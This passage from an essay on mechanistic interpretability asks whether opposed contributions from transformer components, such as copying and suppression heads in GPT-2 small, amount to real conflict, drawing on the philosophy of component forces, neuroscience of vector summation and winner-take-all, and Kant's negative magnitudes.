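The removal test can be misleading about erasure because erasure can pass it. If we delete the erasing heads, L0H2's leftover output reaches the end of the network and should raise "bottom", just as deleting a suppression part raises "Paris". Deleting L0H2 instead is also misleading, because the erasing heads then have nothing to erase and the logit falls by less than L0H2 had added. To detect erasure, we have to change what the earlier part reads and check whether its support for the word changes too.

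Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to partly oppose the previous layer's. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. They suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) likewise interprets a negative cosine between a layer's output and the residual stream as the layer erasing features.

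In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) tested whether a layer rejects particular content from the previous layer by replacing the previous layer's output with a random vector of the same length and rerunning the next layer. If it does, it should write much less against a random vector. In the six models with clear cancellation, the next layer's response to random vectors accounted for 55% to 70% of the effect. A further 26% to 41% came from a general tendency to write against the directions that the previous layer normally uses, and at most 12% depended on what the previous layer had written for the token in question. The random share was lower, 40% to 50%, in three models where the layers cancel only weakly. The next layer also wrote against the helpful and harmful parts of the previous output at nearly the same rate.

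The main cause is that in these models, a neuron that is supposed to be off still outputs a small negative multiple of its input, and many neurons write in roughly the direction they read. Setting these small outputs to zero in a single MLP block moved the cosine from −0.18 to −0.03 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and from −0.22 to +0.03 in Llama-3.2-1B. The cancellation is real, and an intervention removes it, but most of it is not a selective response to the previous layer's content.

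### Which claims of opposition survive

The opposition between copying and suppression heads in GPT-2 small holds up well against all of these problems. The heads are separate parts of the trained network, and changing the suppression heads changes the model's answers. The two kinds of head also push the copied word's logit in opposite directions relative to other words generally, so the opposition doesn't depend on where we set the zero of the logits. L10H7 does resemble an eraser, since it reads an earlier prediction and writes against it. But the copying heads raise "Google" because "Google" is in the prompt, whereas L0H2 favours "bottom" whatever the prompt contains.

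The exact figures are less secure. The shares of the negative contributions that Ortu and colleagues attribute to two heads depend on counting heads rather than neurons and on holding the divisor fixed. The count of 35 components that reproduce the effect of a prohibition in Llama-2 depends on the same choices. A finer split could change these numbers a great deal without changing the model.

Claims based only on the signs of many small contributions are even weaker, because the normalisation can reverse those signs and self-repair can hide the effect of removing any one part. A negative cosine between two layers gives the least support, because it doesn't identify a word or a margin, and most of it would be there regardless of the earlier layer's output.

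## How opposed forces in physics compare

Copying heads and suppression heads may be separate parts of GPT-2 small, but the next-token distribution depends only on the sum of their contributions. Likewise, when several forces act on a body, its acceleration depends only on their vector sum. If one person pushes a cart forward with 4 newtons of force and another pushes it backward with 3, the cart accelerates as it would if one person pushed it forward with 1. Most of us would still say that the two people are pushing against each other.

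In the example about the capital of France, the recall and suppression parts also add 4 and minus 3 to the logit for "Paris". But philosophers disagree about whether the forces of 4 and 3 newtons exist at all when the motion reflects only the net force of 1 newton.

### Adding forces and adding vectors

In *Of the Composition of Causes*, the nineteenth-century philosopher Mill gave the classic statement of the view that combined forces each have their full effect. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up where it would have been had the forces acted one after the other. In such cases, he wrote, "one cause never, properly speaking, defeats or frustrates another". Mill thought that this also holds for opposed causes. If a stream fills a reservoir for half an hour exactly as fast as a drain empties it, the water ends up at the same level as if the drain had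 run alone for half an hour and the stream had then run alone for as long. He contrasted such cases with chemistry, where we can't predict the properties of water by adding up those of hydrogen and oxygen.

Mill's principle holds for logits, as long as we keep the scale of the final normalisation fixed and no part takes another's output as input. The recall part then adds 4 to the logit for "Paris" whether or not the suppression part subtracts 3. The principle fails for probabilities. Adding the recall part raises the probability of "Paris" by 0.76 if the suppression part is absent, but by only 0.24 if it is present. Mill also described cases like the stream and the drain as a "conflict, or mutual interference" between laws, so he evidently didn't think that one side has to lose for there to be a conflict.

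In *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, Cartwright rejected Mill's picture. A body that moves north-east never travels due north or due east. A body pulled equally in opposite directions doesn't move, yet on Mill's account it has gone several feet to the left and several to the right. We add numbers when we calculate, Cartwright wrote, but "Nature does not 'add' forces". In her view, two bodies with both mass and electric charge exert a single force on each other, and neither the law of gravitation nor Coulomb's law for electric charges gives its size.

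Wilson (2009), in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces*, agrees with Cartwright that component forces don't exist but finds a gap in her argument, which is about motions rather than forces. Even if no northward motion is part of a north-eastward one, a northward force could still be part of what causes the north-eastward motion.

Whatever we think about nature, a transformer does add its components' outputs. Cartwright's remark is closer to the truth about logits, because the network multiplies only the total by the unembedding matrix. It never computes the suppression part's −3, which a researcher calculates afterwards from that part's output. The −3 therefore comes from our calculation but describes an output the network really produced.

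### Influences and their results

Lewis Creary replied to Cartwright in 1981 by distinguishing two kinds of law, a reply Spurrett (2001) discusses in *Cartwright on Laws and Composition*. Laws of influence, such as the law of gravitation, describe which forces are present. Laws of action, such as Newton's second law, describe what happens when those forces act together. The law of gravitation can then be true of a charged body that doesn't move as gravity alone would move it, because the law describes a force and not a motion. Creary holds that the component forces are real and the resultant is a mathematical fiction.

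This distinction suits transformers well. A component's weights correspond to a law of influence, because they determine its output for a given residual stream. Addition, normalisation, unembedding and softmax together correspond to a law of action. Cartwright objected that most sciences have no general law of action. For example, differences in temperature and concentration can both cause a flow in a liquid, but the equation that combines them works only for that kind of case. A transformer has a general rule for combining its components' outputs because engineers built it that way.

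If Creary is right, the suppression part exerts a real influence against "Paris" even when the model answers "Paris". But as Rowbottom notes in *On Component Forces in Physics*, Creary counted a component force as natural only if it arises directly from a real physical cause, and not if we get it merely by resolving a vector on paper. By that test, the −3 would count, but an invented pair such as +101 and −100 would not. Creary's claim that the resultant is a fiction, however, doesn't apply to transformers, because the total in the residual stream is a vector that the network stores and uses.

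Wilson takes the opposite view, that only the resultant force exists. The resultant is enough to cause the acceleration, and so are the component forces acting together. But the resultant is not the same thing as the components, because they differ in size and direction. If both existed, every such acceleration would have two complete causes, which seems absurd. Wilson rejects the components rather than the resultant because Newton's second law, as physicists normally write it, relates acceleration to a single force. We also seem to feel resultants, as when a rider on a spinning fairground ride feels one force pinning her to the wall.

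Rowbottom disputes both reasons. At least one popular university textbook writes the second law with an explicit sum of forces. As for what we feel, he imagines two spring-loaded boxing gloves that punch equally hard, one with a single strong spring and the other with two weaker springs side by side. A person could tell them apart by looking at the mechanism, but not by being punched, however often. Similarly, someone who only samples answers from two models with the same probabilities can't tell the models apart.

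Wilson's argument against component forces does not work for transformers, because nothing in a transformer has two complete causes. The components cause the total, and the total causes the next-token distribution. If the argument did work, only the total would cause the distribution, and opposed contributions would be only a way of calculating the total. Wilson rejects a similar defence of component forces, on which they cause the resultant. A force that acts alone can accelerate a body directly, so several forces together should be able to do so without a resultant. A transformer's components have no such direct route. Even if only one component wrote anything, its vector would reach the unembedding matrix only as the total in the stream.

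### Forces that block each other

Massin, in *The Composition of Forces*, argues that components and resultants are both real, but that they don't cause the same acceleration twice because the resultant is part of the components. Every force has the power to accelerate a body and the power to prevent an equal and opposite force from doing so, and it exercises exactly one of these at any moment. If a force is only partly opposed, one part accelerates the body and the other blocks the opposing force. The resultant is what remains of the component forces after excluding the parts that block each other. Massin calls this view residualism.

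Massin illustrates this with characters from *Romeo and Juliet*. Tybalt pushes Romeo towards a cliff with a force of 20 newtons, and Juliet pulls him back with 10. Her force and half of Tybalt's block each other, and the other half of Tybalt's sends Romeo over the edge. Massin concludes that Tybalt is fully causally responsible for the fall. If we instead divided each person's force by the resultant, Tybalt's share would be 200% and Juliet's −100%, which makes no sense as a division of responsibility. Romeo's actual acceleration does depend on Juliet, since he would have accelerated faster without her, but Massin holds that her force made a difference to the acceleration without contributing to it.

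Residualism gives the strongest support for calling contributions opposed, because it implies that each one acts on the other. On this view, three of recall's four units and suppression's three units block each other, leaving one unit of recall as the whole logit for "Paris". If the model answers "Paris", suppression made that answer less likely but contributed nothing to it.

However, the division of credit depends on which margin is measured. "Lutetia" leads "Paris" by 1, because suppression and the third part together add 5 to that margin and recall subtracts 4. Suppression therefore contributes to the lead of "Lutetia" over "Paris" but not to the lead of "Paris" over "unknown". This seems right, since lowering "Paris" raises every other word relative to it.

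Residualism is harder to apply to all the logits at once. When two horses on opposite banks of a canal pull a barge, Massin splits each horse's pull into a part along the barge's path and a part at right angles to it. The parts at right angles cancel, and the parts along the path add up to the resultant. Physical space determines which directions are at right angles. In a transformer, this depends on which space we use, because two vectors at right angles in the residual stream will usually not be at right angles after multiplication by the unembedding matrix. So we can use residualism to say definitely which parts cancel for one margin at a time, but not for a component's whole output.

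It is also unclear what "blocking" adds to the subtraction, since we could describe any sum with terms of both signs as one in which some terms block others. For forces, Massin has independent evidence of something more than subtraction, because blocked forces usually have a detectable effect on the body.

### Whether cancelled logits leave a trace

When two equally strong teams pull on a rope, the rope stays where it is, but it is taut and may snap. Massin points out that opposed forces on an extended body put it under stress, either compression or tension. We can feel this stress and measure it with a spring balance. To keep the barge from splitting, we would have to reinforce it across its width, along the line where the two horses' pulls cancel.

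Wilson doesn't accept stress as proof of component forces. Two evenly matched arm wrestlers feel a pressure that they didn't feel when their hands were just touching, although the resultant force on each hand is zero in both cases. Wilson suggests that differences in potential energy and in the positions of the hands' parts could explain the pressure without component forces. Even on that explanation, a hand under two balanced pushes is in a different state from a hand that isn't being pushed.

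The final logits have no such difference. Contributions of four and minus three sum to one, and softmax gives the same probabilities however the network arrived at that sum. This is partly because the two teams pull on different ends of the rope, whereas all the contributions to a logit are added into the same number.

Opposed forces in physics can also balance without producing stress. Suppose every piece of a body carries electric charge in exact proportion to its mass, and a uniform electric field holds the body up against gravity. If we ignore the repulsion between the body's own charges, each piece is balanced on its own, and nothing squeezes or stretches the body. Massin's claim that every force shows up as either stress or acceleration seems to fail here. There is still good reason to say that two opposed forces act on the body, because it would fall if someone switched off the field.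 The absence of stress in the logits is therefore not decisive evidence against real opposition.

Cancelled contributions can also affect other components in the network. If the suppression part is several layers after the recall part, the components between them read a stream that still strongly favours "Paris", which may affect what they write. If the two parts are heads in the same layer, no component reads the stream with only one of their outputs in it.

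Two vectors that cancel on one logit may not cancel in other directions. The remainder can lengthen the residual stream vector, and the final normalisation then shrinks every logit margin. But this effect comes from the parts that didn't cancel, so it is not much like the stress that opposed forces produce in an object.

Opposed forces and opposed logit contributions are most alike when one side is removed. If one arm wrestler suddenly lets go, the other's hand slams into the table, and if a researcher removes the component that suppresses "Paris", the probability of "Paris" jumps. But the wrestlers can feel the strain even while neither is winning, whereas nobody can detect the opposition from the final logits without intervening.

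### Sources and reactions

Massin's earlier draft, *When Forces Meet Each Other* (2011), gives several reasons to think that gravity and air resistance are two distinct forces on a falling apple. The Earth exerts one and the air exerts the other. Gravity acts throughout the apple, while air resistance acts only on its skin. Each force has its own law. One can also stop without the other, since the apple would keep falling if the air vanished.

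A transformer's components mostly meet these tests. Each has its own weights, and we can often say what it reads, as when a copying head takes "Google" from the prompt. The last test is harder to pass. A suppression component that responds to recall may write nothing once recall is gone, so it can look more like a correction than an opponent.

Air resistance acts on a falling apple only because gravity has set the apple moving, and a chair pushes up on you only because you are pressing down on it. Physicists still count both as real forces that oppose gravity. This suggests that a component's contribution to the logits can depend on an earlier component's contribution and still oppose it, although we then can't assume that it will stay the same size when we remove the earlier one.

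In *Forces in a true and physical sense*, Dethier argues that the forces we should believe in are those that correspond to physical interactions, such as collisions and gravitational attraction. Wilson and Massin both rely on the idea that a body has only one real acceleration, which a single resultant force must cause. Dethier replies that Newtonian physics doesn't single out any such acceleration. For someone standing on the ground, the total force on a falling stone points towards the centre of the Earth, but in a frame that takes in the whole solar system, it points towards the solar system's centre of mass.

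Two sets of forces with the same sum have the same effect on the body they act on, but they can have different effects elsewhere. This follows from Newton's third law, which says that when one body exerts a force on another, the second exerts an equal and opposite force on the first. Astronomers can check for these other effects. Urbain Le Verrier postulated the planet Neptune to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers soon found it. He tried to explain Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan. In 1882 Simon Newcomb objected that no planet or group of planets could have the required effect on Mercury without also disturbing the orbits of Mercury and Venus in other ways.

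Part of Dethier's argument carries over, because two ways of splitting the same logit can differ in what they imply about the rest of the network. The output of L10H7, a suppression head in GPT-2 small, affects how strongly L11H10, a suppression head in the next layer, acts. An invented pair of contributions, such as +101 and −100, affects nothing. By Dethier's standard, L10H7's effect on L11H10 is a good reason to treat its contribution as real.

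But the sum has no evident counterpart to Newton's third law. When a suppression head lowers the logit for "Google", no reaction acts on the head. Massin (2009) argues in *The Metaphysics of Forces* that forces are symmetrical relations, and writing to the residual stream is clearly not symmetrical. A later component can respond to an earlier one, but the earlier one can't respond in turn while the network computes a single distribution. Heads in the same layer can't respond to each other at all. Two people pushing on opposite sides of a cart can each feel the other push harder, whereas at most one of two opposed heads can respond to the other in any similar way.

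### Votes for different words

In the cases so far, one part of the model raises a word's logit and another part lowers it. Researchers also speak of competition when one part raises the logit of "Paris" and another raises the logit of "Lutetia". These two contributions are vectors that don't point in opposite directions, unlike the pulls of two teams in a tug of war.

Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and let a vote for a token be a vector with 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. We first centre each vote by subtracting the average, 1/V, from every entry, so that a shift common to all tokens doesn't count. Multiplying two such votes entry by entry and adding up the results gives their dot product:

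2 × (1 − 1/V) × (−1/V) + (V − 2) × 1/V² = −1/V

The squared length of each vote is 1 − 1/V. The cosine of the angle between them is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cosine = (−1/V) / (1 − 1/V) = −1/(V − 1)

The cosine depends only on the direction of the votes, not their strength. A vote against a token is the vote for it with every sign reversed, so the two always have a cosine of −1.

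| Vocabulary size | Votes for two different tokens | A vote for a token and a vote against it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 | −0.11 | −1 |
| 50,000 | −0.00002 | −1 |

With only two tokens, a vote for one is equivalent to a vote against the other. With 50,000, votes for two different tokens are nearly perpendicular, at an angle of about 90.001 degrees, because a vote against "Paris" is equivalent to an equal vote for each of the other 49,999 tokens, and a vote for "Lutetia" supports only one of them.

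Contributions to the logits of different words are therefore much more like Mill's northward and eastward forces than like forces pulling in opposite directions, because each has its full effect regardless of the other. In the iPhone experiment, "Apple" and "Google" both ended up with logits of about 15, which would be strange if raising one lowered the other. A head that lowers the "Google" logit, however, directly opposes the heads that raise it.

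Components that raise the logits of different tokens oppose each other only in their effect on the difference between those logits. A northward push and an eastward push would oppose each other in the same way if we cared only about whether the body had gone further north or further east. This comparison matters in a language model because the model can emit only one token at a time, so it can't blend "Paris" and "Lutetia" the way a body can move north-east.

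The near-zero cosine also depends on treating all 50,000 tokens as equally important, including those that would make no sense as an answer. We could instead weight each token by the probability that the model gives it, both when we subtract the average and when we compute the cosine. For two tokens with probabilities *p* and *q*, the cosine then becomes

cosine = −√( p × q / ((1 − p) × (1 − q)) )

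In the example, the cosine between a vote for "Paris" (probability 0.245) and a vote for "Lutetia" (0.665) is −0.80. It would be −1 if the two words shared all the probability. Votes for the two leading words can therefore be strongly opposed by this measure. But the weights come from softmax, which makes the words share a fixed total probability, and not from adding the components' outputs. A vote for a word and a vote against it have a cosine of −1 with either weighting.

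Real components rarely raise only one word. A head that raises "Paris" may raise other capitals as well, so the outputs of two heads that raise different cities most could easily have a positive cosine. To find out whether two heads are opposed, we have to measure their outputs, because knowing which word each one raises most isn't enough.

The cart shows that opposed influences can be real even though they add up to a single result, but not that every sum with positive and negative terms involves real opposition. Massin compares a resultant force to a person's wealth, which is her assets minus her debts. Someone with assets of $4 million and debts of $3 million is worth as much as someone with $1 million and no debts. The first person is in a riskier position if her assets lose value, but her house and her mortgage aren't pushing against each other.

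## How vector summation in neural populations compares

Nervous systems also combine many signals into one result. When a monkey reaches for a piece of fruit, many neurons in its motor cortex are active, but the arm moves in a single direction. Neuroscientists often model this as a sum of vectors, which makes it a closer comparison to a residual stream than two people pushing a cart. They have also tested what happens when two groups of neurons signal different movements, and they tend to call only some of the outcomes "competition."

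### The population vector

A typical neuron in the arm area of motor cortex has a preferred direction, for which it fires most, and its firing falls off gradually as the movement turns away from that direction. One neuron is therefore a poor guide to where the arm is going. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal population coding of movement direction*, recovered the direction from the whole population by adding vectors:

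population vector = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here cᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the preferred direction of neuron *i*, and wᵢ is the change in that neuron's firing during the movement. The sum of the weighted arrows pointed the way the arm moved. A neuron that fires less than usual has a negative weight, so it adds an arrow pointing away from its preferred direction, much as a suppression head lowers the logit of the word it attends to.

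The medicinal leech bends away from a touch, and only four pressure-sensitive neurons in each segment carry information about where the touch was, so the vector sum can be checked by hand. According to Tsytsarev, Volnova and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding*, the neurons' preferred locations are evenly spaced around the body, and each neuron's firing follows a cosine curve. Suppose a touch lands 20° from one neuron's preferred location and 70° from its neighbour's. The first neuron fires in proportion to cos 20°, or 0.94, and the second in proportion to cos 70°, or 0.34. The other two are more than 90° away and don't fire. Two arrows of these lengths, each pointing toward its neuron's preferred location, add up to an arrow pointing at the touch, exactly 20° from the first.

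In real leeches, the spike counts of the four neurons locate a touch with a typical error of about 11°, while the bend is off by about 29°. The counts are therefore precise enough that the leech could be using a sum like this one, although this doesn't prove that it does. It would be odd to say that the two active neurons compete, since the right answer lies between their preferred locations and depends on both.

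### Adding, averaging and picking a winner

Now suppose that two equally strong signals indicate movements in quite different directions, 0° and 90°. In 1997, Lisberger and Ferrera, in *Vector Averaging for Smooth Pursuit Eye Movements Initiated by Two Moving Targets*, compared three rules that the brain might use to combine them:

| Rule | Calculation | Direction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector summation | (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) | 45° | 1.41 |
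| Vector averaging | (1, 1) / 2 = (0.5, 0.5) | 45° | 0.71 |
| Winner-take-all | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0° or 90° | 1 |

Summation and averaging give the same direction but different sizes. Under winner-take-all, only the strongest signal counts, so when the signals are equal, noise determines the outcome.

Lisberger and Ferrera showed monkeys two spots moving in different directions for 150 milliseconds. One spot then vanished, and the monkey had to follow the other. The monkeys' eyes started to move before the monkeys could know which spot would remain. Their eyes first moved in an intermediate direction, with about the acceleration that averaging predicts, and very few responses fitted either of the other rules. The monkeys found it hard to avoid averaging unless they had trained for a long time with a cue that identified the target.

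A language model behaves differently when it gives two words equal logits. If "Paris" and "Lutetia" have the same logit and every other word's logit is much lower, softmax gives each of the two a probability of about one half. Over many samples, the model writes each word about half the time and never a word in between. The output looks like winner-take-all, even though the network added its components' outputs as usual. In animals, researchers can often stimulate neurons directly to find out what produces a compromise or a choice.

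### Two sites in the superior colliculus

The superior colliculus, in the midbrain, steers saccades, the rapid jumps our eyes make several times a second. Its neurons form a map in which each place corresponds to a jump of a certain size and direction. Robinson, and later Nota and Gnadt, stimulated two places on the map at once. *Double Stimulation in a Spiking Neural Network Model of the Midbrain* (Kasap and van Opstal, 2018) recounts that the resulting eye movement resembled an average of the jumps that each place produced alone, weighted by the strengths of the stimulating currents.

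Kasap and van Opstal (2019), in *Microstimulation in a spiking neural network model of the midbrain superior colliculus*, give the two main proposals for how the brain reads this map. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

averaging: S = (F₁M₁ + … + FₙMₙ) / (F₁ + … + Fₙ)

linear summation: S = ζ × (K₁M₁ + … + KₙMₙ)

S is the eye movement, and Mᵢ is the jump that corresponds to neuron *i*'s place on the map. Fᵢ is the neuron's firing rate, Kᵢ is the number of spikes it has fired so far, and ζ is a small constant. In the summation formula, every spike moves the eyes by a tiny fixed amount, so the growing sum describes the path and speed of the movement as well as its end point.

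The results from stimulating two places at once seem to favour averaging. If one place produces an eye jump of 10° to the right and the other a jump of 10° upwards, summation predicts a diagonal jump of 14.1°, whereas an equal average predicts 7.1°. But other evidence favours summation. Currents barely strong enough to move the eyes produce smaller and slower jumps, although an average should stay the same if every neuron fires less. Inactivating a small part of the map also slows the eyes down, which averaging doesn't explain.

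One way to reconcile these findings is to add a limit, so that the movement stops once the whole population has fired a fixed number of spikes, N. The K's then add up to N, and we can rewrite the sum as

S = ζN × (K₁M₁ + … + KₙMₙ) / (K₁ + … + Kₙ)

This is a weighted average multiplied by a constant. A system that only adds can therefore behave like one that averages, as long as something fixes the total.

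In their 2018 model, Kasap and van Opstal left out the limit and had the neurons inhibit one another instead. A simulated electrode directly activates about 50 neurons, which recruit about 5,000 others fairly close by through short-range excitation, while longer-range inhibition restrains the total activity. Adding up the spikes then reproduces most of the averaging seen in experiments. They describe the connections as "soft winner-take-all" because the most active neuron shapes the activity of the others without silencing them. Neurons can therefore inhibit one another while the eyes still land at a compromise position.

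### Stimulating the visual cortex

Neurons in area MT, a part of the visual cortex, each respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion. *Middle temporal visual area microstimulation influences veridical judgments of motion direction* (Nichols and Newsome, 2002) describes an experiment in which monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots and then looked at the point on a surrounding ring towards which the dots had moved. On some trials, the experimenters also stimulated MT neurons tuned to a different direction. The monkeys could choose any point on the ring, including those between the two directions.

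To tell compromises from winners, Nichols and Newsome used an index called R, which Liu and Wang (2008), in *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment*, explain. The researchers first find the median choice when the monkey sees clear motion without stimulation, then the median choice when they stimulate MT while the dots move at random. These two directions are the edges of a wedge. For trials with both clear motion and stimulation,

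R = share of choices inside the wedge / 0.5

If the monkey averages the two signals, every choice falls inside the wedge and R is 2. If it follows only one signal each time, the choices scatter around the wedge's two edges, about half fall inside, and R is 1.

R was close to 2 when the two directions were similar and approached 1 when they were nearly opposite. Nichols and Newsome concluded that neurons with widely different preferred directions "can cooperate to shape direction estimates", while those with nearly opposite ones "seem to compete". They put the border at about 140°. Over a range of intermediate separations, R levelled off between 1 and 2. That could mean that the two signals were averaged on some trials and that one alone determined the choice on others, but R would also rise above 1 if one signal largely determined the choice on every trial and the other shifted it slightly.

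Liu and Wang simulated this experiment with a network of 2,048 excitatory and 512 inhibitory neurons, always reading out its choice as a population vector. When the two directions were 70° apart, the activity merged into one peak between them. When they were 180° apart, two separate peaks formed, and because both drove the same inhibitory neurons, one peak almost always suppressed the other before the trial ended. At intermediate separations, the outcome varied from trial to trial. Increasing the viewing time from one second to two made a single winner more common. The same summation could therefore produce a compromise or a single winner, depending on how the neurons had affected one another beforehand.

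How signals combine also depends on the distance between them across the cortex. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) describes an experiment in which Ghose and Maunsell stimulated pairs of sites in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and monkeys reported whether they detected anything. When the sites were less than 1 mm apart, detection depended on the sum of the two currents. When they were further apart, it depended only on the larger current.

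Cicmil and Krug take the second result to indicate a "winner-takes-all" competition, but the signals may not be competing. If two smoke alarms go off in a house, whether you wake up depends mostly on the louder one, even though neither makes the other quieter. Cicmil and Krug also caution that the brain may combine artificial stimulation differently from natural signals.

*Linking neural population formatting to function* (Ruff, Markman and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest contrast. Two monkeys again judged the direction of moving dots by looking at a ring, but some parts of the ring now yielded more juice than others. The researchers stimulated 50 sites in MT and 33 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions. When they stimulated MT, the monkeys chose directions midway between the dots' motion and the stimulated neurons' preferred direction. When they stimulated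 prefrontal cortex, the choices had two peaks. The monkeys sometimes reported the dots' direction and sometimes the stimulated neurons' preferred direction, "but never in between".

Ruff and colleagues weakened the motion to test whether stimulation had simply been stronger, relative to the dots, in one area than in the other. The difference between the areas remained. In MT, the compromise moved closer to the stimulated direction, while in prefrontal cortex the stimulated direction won more often. The task also mattered, because when every part of the ring earned the same reward, stimulating MT occasionally produced a winner too, if the two directions were more than 150° apart.

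### Whether the components or the words compete

Much of this literature treats competition and summation as alternatives. In *Integration across directions in dynamic random dot displays*, Zohary, Scase and Braddick define the winner-take-all model by a "competition between different direction-specific channels" and contrast it with vector summation. Under that usage, a transformer's components don't compete, because the network adds their outputs.

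Neuroscientists don't use the word "competition" uniformly, though. *Sequential Activity of Simultaneously Recorded Neurons in the Superior Colliculus During Curved Saccades* attributes the choice of a saccade to "competition between the populations of neurons" for different targets, even though its title concerns curved eye movements, which suggests that more than one target influenced the path. How neuroscientists use the word also can't settle what happens inside a transformer, but their distinction is useful because it leads us to ask what could win there.

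Suppose one part of a model adds 3 to the logit for "Paris", and two other parts each add 2 to the logit for "Lutetia". The network sums these contributions, so "Lutetia" leads by 4 to 3 and is the more probable word. If the strongest part alone decided the answer, it would be "Paris". The forbidden-word experiment on Llama-2 is consistent with summation, because a readout that used only the strongest component would have missed nearly all of the prohibition's effect.

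The model chooses a token only after the components' outputs have been summed into the logits. Taking the most probable token is strictly winner-take-all, but the candidates are tokens, not components. Sampling is less strict, since a token with a probability of 0.3 is still chosen three times in ten. This resembles the two-peaked choices of the monkeys with prefrontal stimulation, but it doesn't show that the components themselves worked in a winner-take-all way.

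Ruff and colleagues' simulation illustrates that picking the highest-scoring option at the end does not make the earlier steps competitive. They built an artificial network with one module that resembled MT and another that resembled prefrontal cortex, and its choice was always the direction with the highest expected reward. Disturbing the prefrontal-like module produced a two-peaked distribution of choices, while disturbing the MT-like module produced compromises, even though the final step was the same.

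So the neuroscientists' usage supports saying that words compete to be the output, and it counts against saying that components compete merely because they favour different words. It gives less guidance on a copying head and a suppression head that push the same logit in opposite directions. The nearest case in MT is a pair of equally strong signals for opposite directions. Their vector average has no direction, so the monkey has to choose one some other way. But contributions of +4 and −4 to a logit sum to zero, which is a usable score, so the network has nothing left to resolve.

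### When there is a word in between

The lack of a word between "Paris" and "Lutetia" is partly an accident of vocabulary. Suppose that a prompt gives the size of a crowd as 20 in one sentence and 40 in another, and that the model has a single token for each number. One component raises "20" and another raises "40". Each token's row of the unembedding matrix plays a role like a neuron's preferred direction. Let the rows be (1, 0) for "20", (0, 1) for "40" and (0.7, 0.7) for "30", and let the two components write (2, 0) and (0, 2) to the stream. With the normalisation set aside, the total is (2, 2), and the results are:

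| | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit from the first component | 2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Logit from the second component | 0 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The most probable answer is now "30", although neither component gave it the largest logit contribution. Equal logits for two words don't rule out a compromise if a third word gains from both contributions. We would have to test whether real models arrange their number tokens like this. Prompts with two conflicting quantities would be a fairer comparison with the ring in the monkey experiments than prompts about capital cities. If such a model did answer "30", we would still need to look inside it, because an earlier component might have computed the average and written it directly.

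### Where a transformer averages

A transformer also contains an exact counterpart to vector averaging, inside its attention heads. The weights in a head's average come from applying softmax to a score for each position. If position *i* has score sᵢ and vector vᵢ, the average is

(e^s₁ v₁ + … + e^sₙ vₙ) / (e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ)

This is the averaging formula for the colliculus, with e^sᵢ in place of the firing rate. If two positions have equal scores and the rest score far lower, the head mixes their two vectors about equally. If one of the two scores 5 higher than the other, it gets over 99% of the weight, which is close to winner-take-all. One position can gain weight only if others lose it. The neuroscientists' sense of competition therefore fits the positions within a head better than it fits the components that write to the residual stream.

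Lisberger and Ferrera could distinguish summing from averaging because an average moves the eyes less than a sum does. But in a transformer's residual stream, the difference doesn't affect the model's prediction. If we halved the output of every component, including the embedding, the final normalisation would undo the change and the probabilities would stay the same.

### Settling over time

The larger difference between brains and transformers is in how signals interact before the readout. In Liu and Wang's simulation, the two groups of neurons often become more active together at first and then diverge, and each group affects the other throughout the trial by way of the shared inhibition. A small lead can grow until one group is nearly silent. A transformer runs only once through its layers for each token, so two heads can't go back and forth until one of them gives way. (Whether conflict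 requires such mutual inhibition is a separate question.)

Liu and Wang predict that their network is more likely to average directions when it has to respond quickly, and more likely to settle on one when it has a longer viewing time. A standard transformer can't spend longer on a single prediction when the choice is close, because it uses the same number of layers whether two words are tied or one is far ahead.

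Something more like settling can happen over a longer answer. If "Paris" and "Lutetia" are tied and the model samples "Lutetia", that word becomes part of the text that every later prediction depends on. The next sentence may then be about Roman Gaul, which can give "Lutetia" a large lead over "Paris" in later predictions. But this feedback runs through the word the model wrote, after the components' contributions to that choice have been added.

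## What a sum would need to count as conflict

Two groups of neurons can hold each other back until one goes quiet, whereas a transformer simply adds the outputs of two heads in the same layer. Some people will conclude that the heads don't conflict, and others that they conflict in a simpler way. They may just be using the word differently, so it helps to list what a sum might need before we call it a conflict. Roughly from the weakest condition to the strongest, the candidates are:

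1. The sources would have incompatible results.
2. Each source would produce its result if the other were absent.
3. The losing side leaves a trace, so a balance between strong opponents differs from a balance between weak ones.
4. The sources affect one another as well as the total.
5. Something regulates the sources or has a stake in the outcome.

### Opposition without contradiction

The first two conditions go back to the philosopher Immanuel Kant's *Elucidation of the concept of negative magnitudes in general* (1763), which distinguishes two ways in which one thing can cancel another. In a logical opposition, we affirm and deny the same thing at once, and nothing results. For example, no body can be both moving and, in the same sense, not moving. In a real opposition, a body can have a force driving it one way and, at the same time, an equal tendency the other way. The result is rest,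 which is a possible state. Kant insists that this is still "a true opposition".

Contributions of +4 and −3 to the logit for "Paris" don't contradict each other. They would only if the logit itself were both 4 and −3. So the model's single, consistent total is no evidence against real opposition among its terms.

Fugate (2016), in *Kant and Leibniz on negative Magnitudes*, restates Kant's idea as a three-part test. If A is present without B, then *a* follows. If B is present without A, then *b* follows. If both are present, neither *a* nor *b* follows. Suppose one wind would carry a ship four miles out and another would carry it three miles back. These results are incompatible because the ship can't end up in both places, but the winds can blow together, and then the ship ends up one mile out. The recall and suppression parts in the example about the capital of France have the same numbers.

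The three parts aren't quite enough, because they also hold when we average forecasts of a 60% and an 80% chance of rain to 70%, even though both forecasters expect rain. Fugate adds that *a* and *b* are negative magnitudes of each other, amounts of the same quantity with opposite signs. Opposite signs require a zero point, and a logit margin has a natural one, because the two words are equally probable when the margin is zero.

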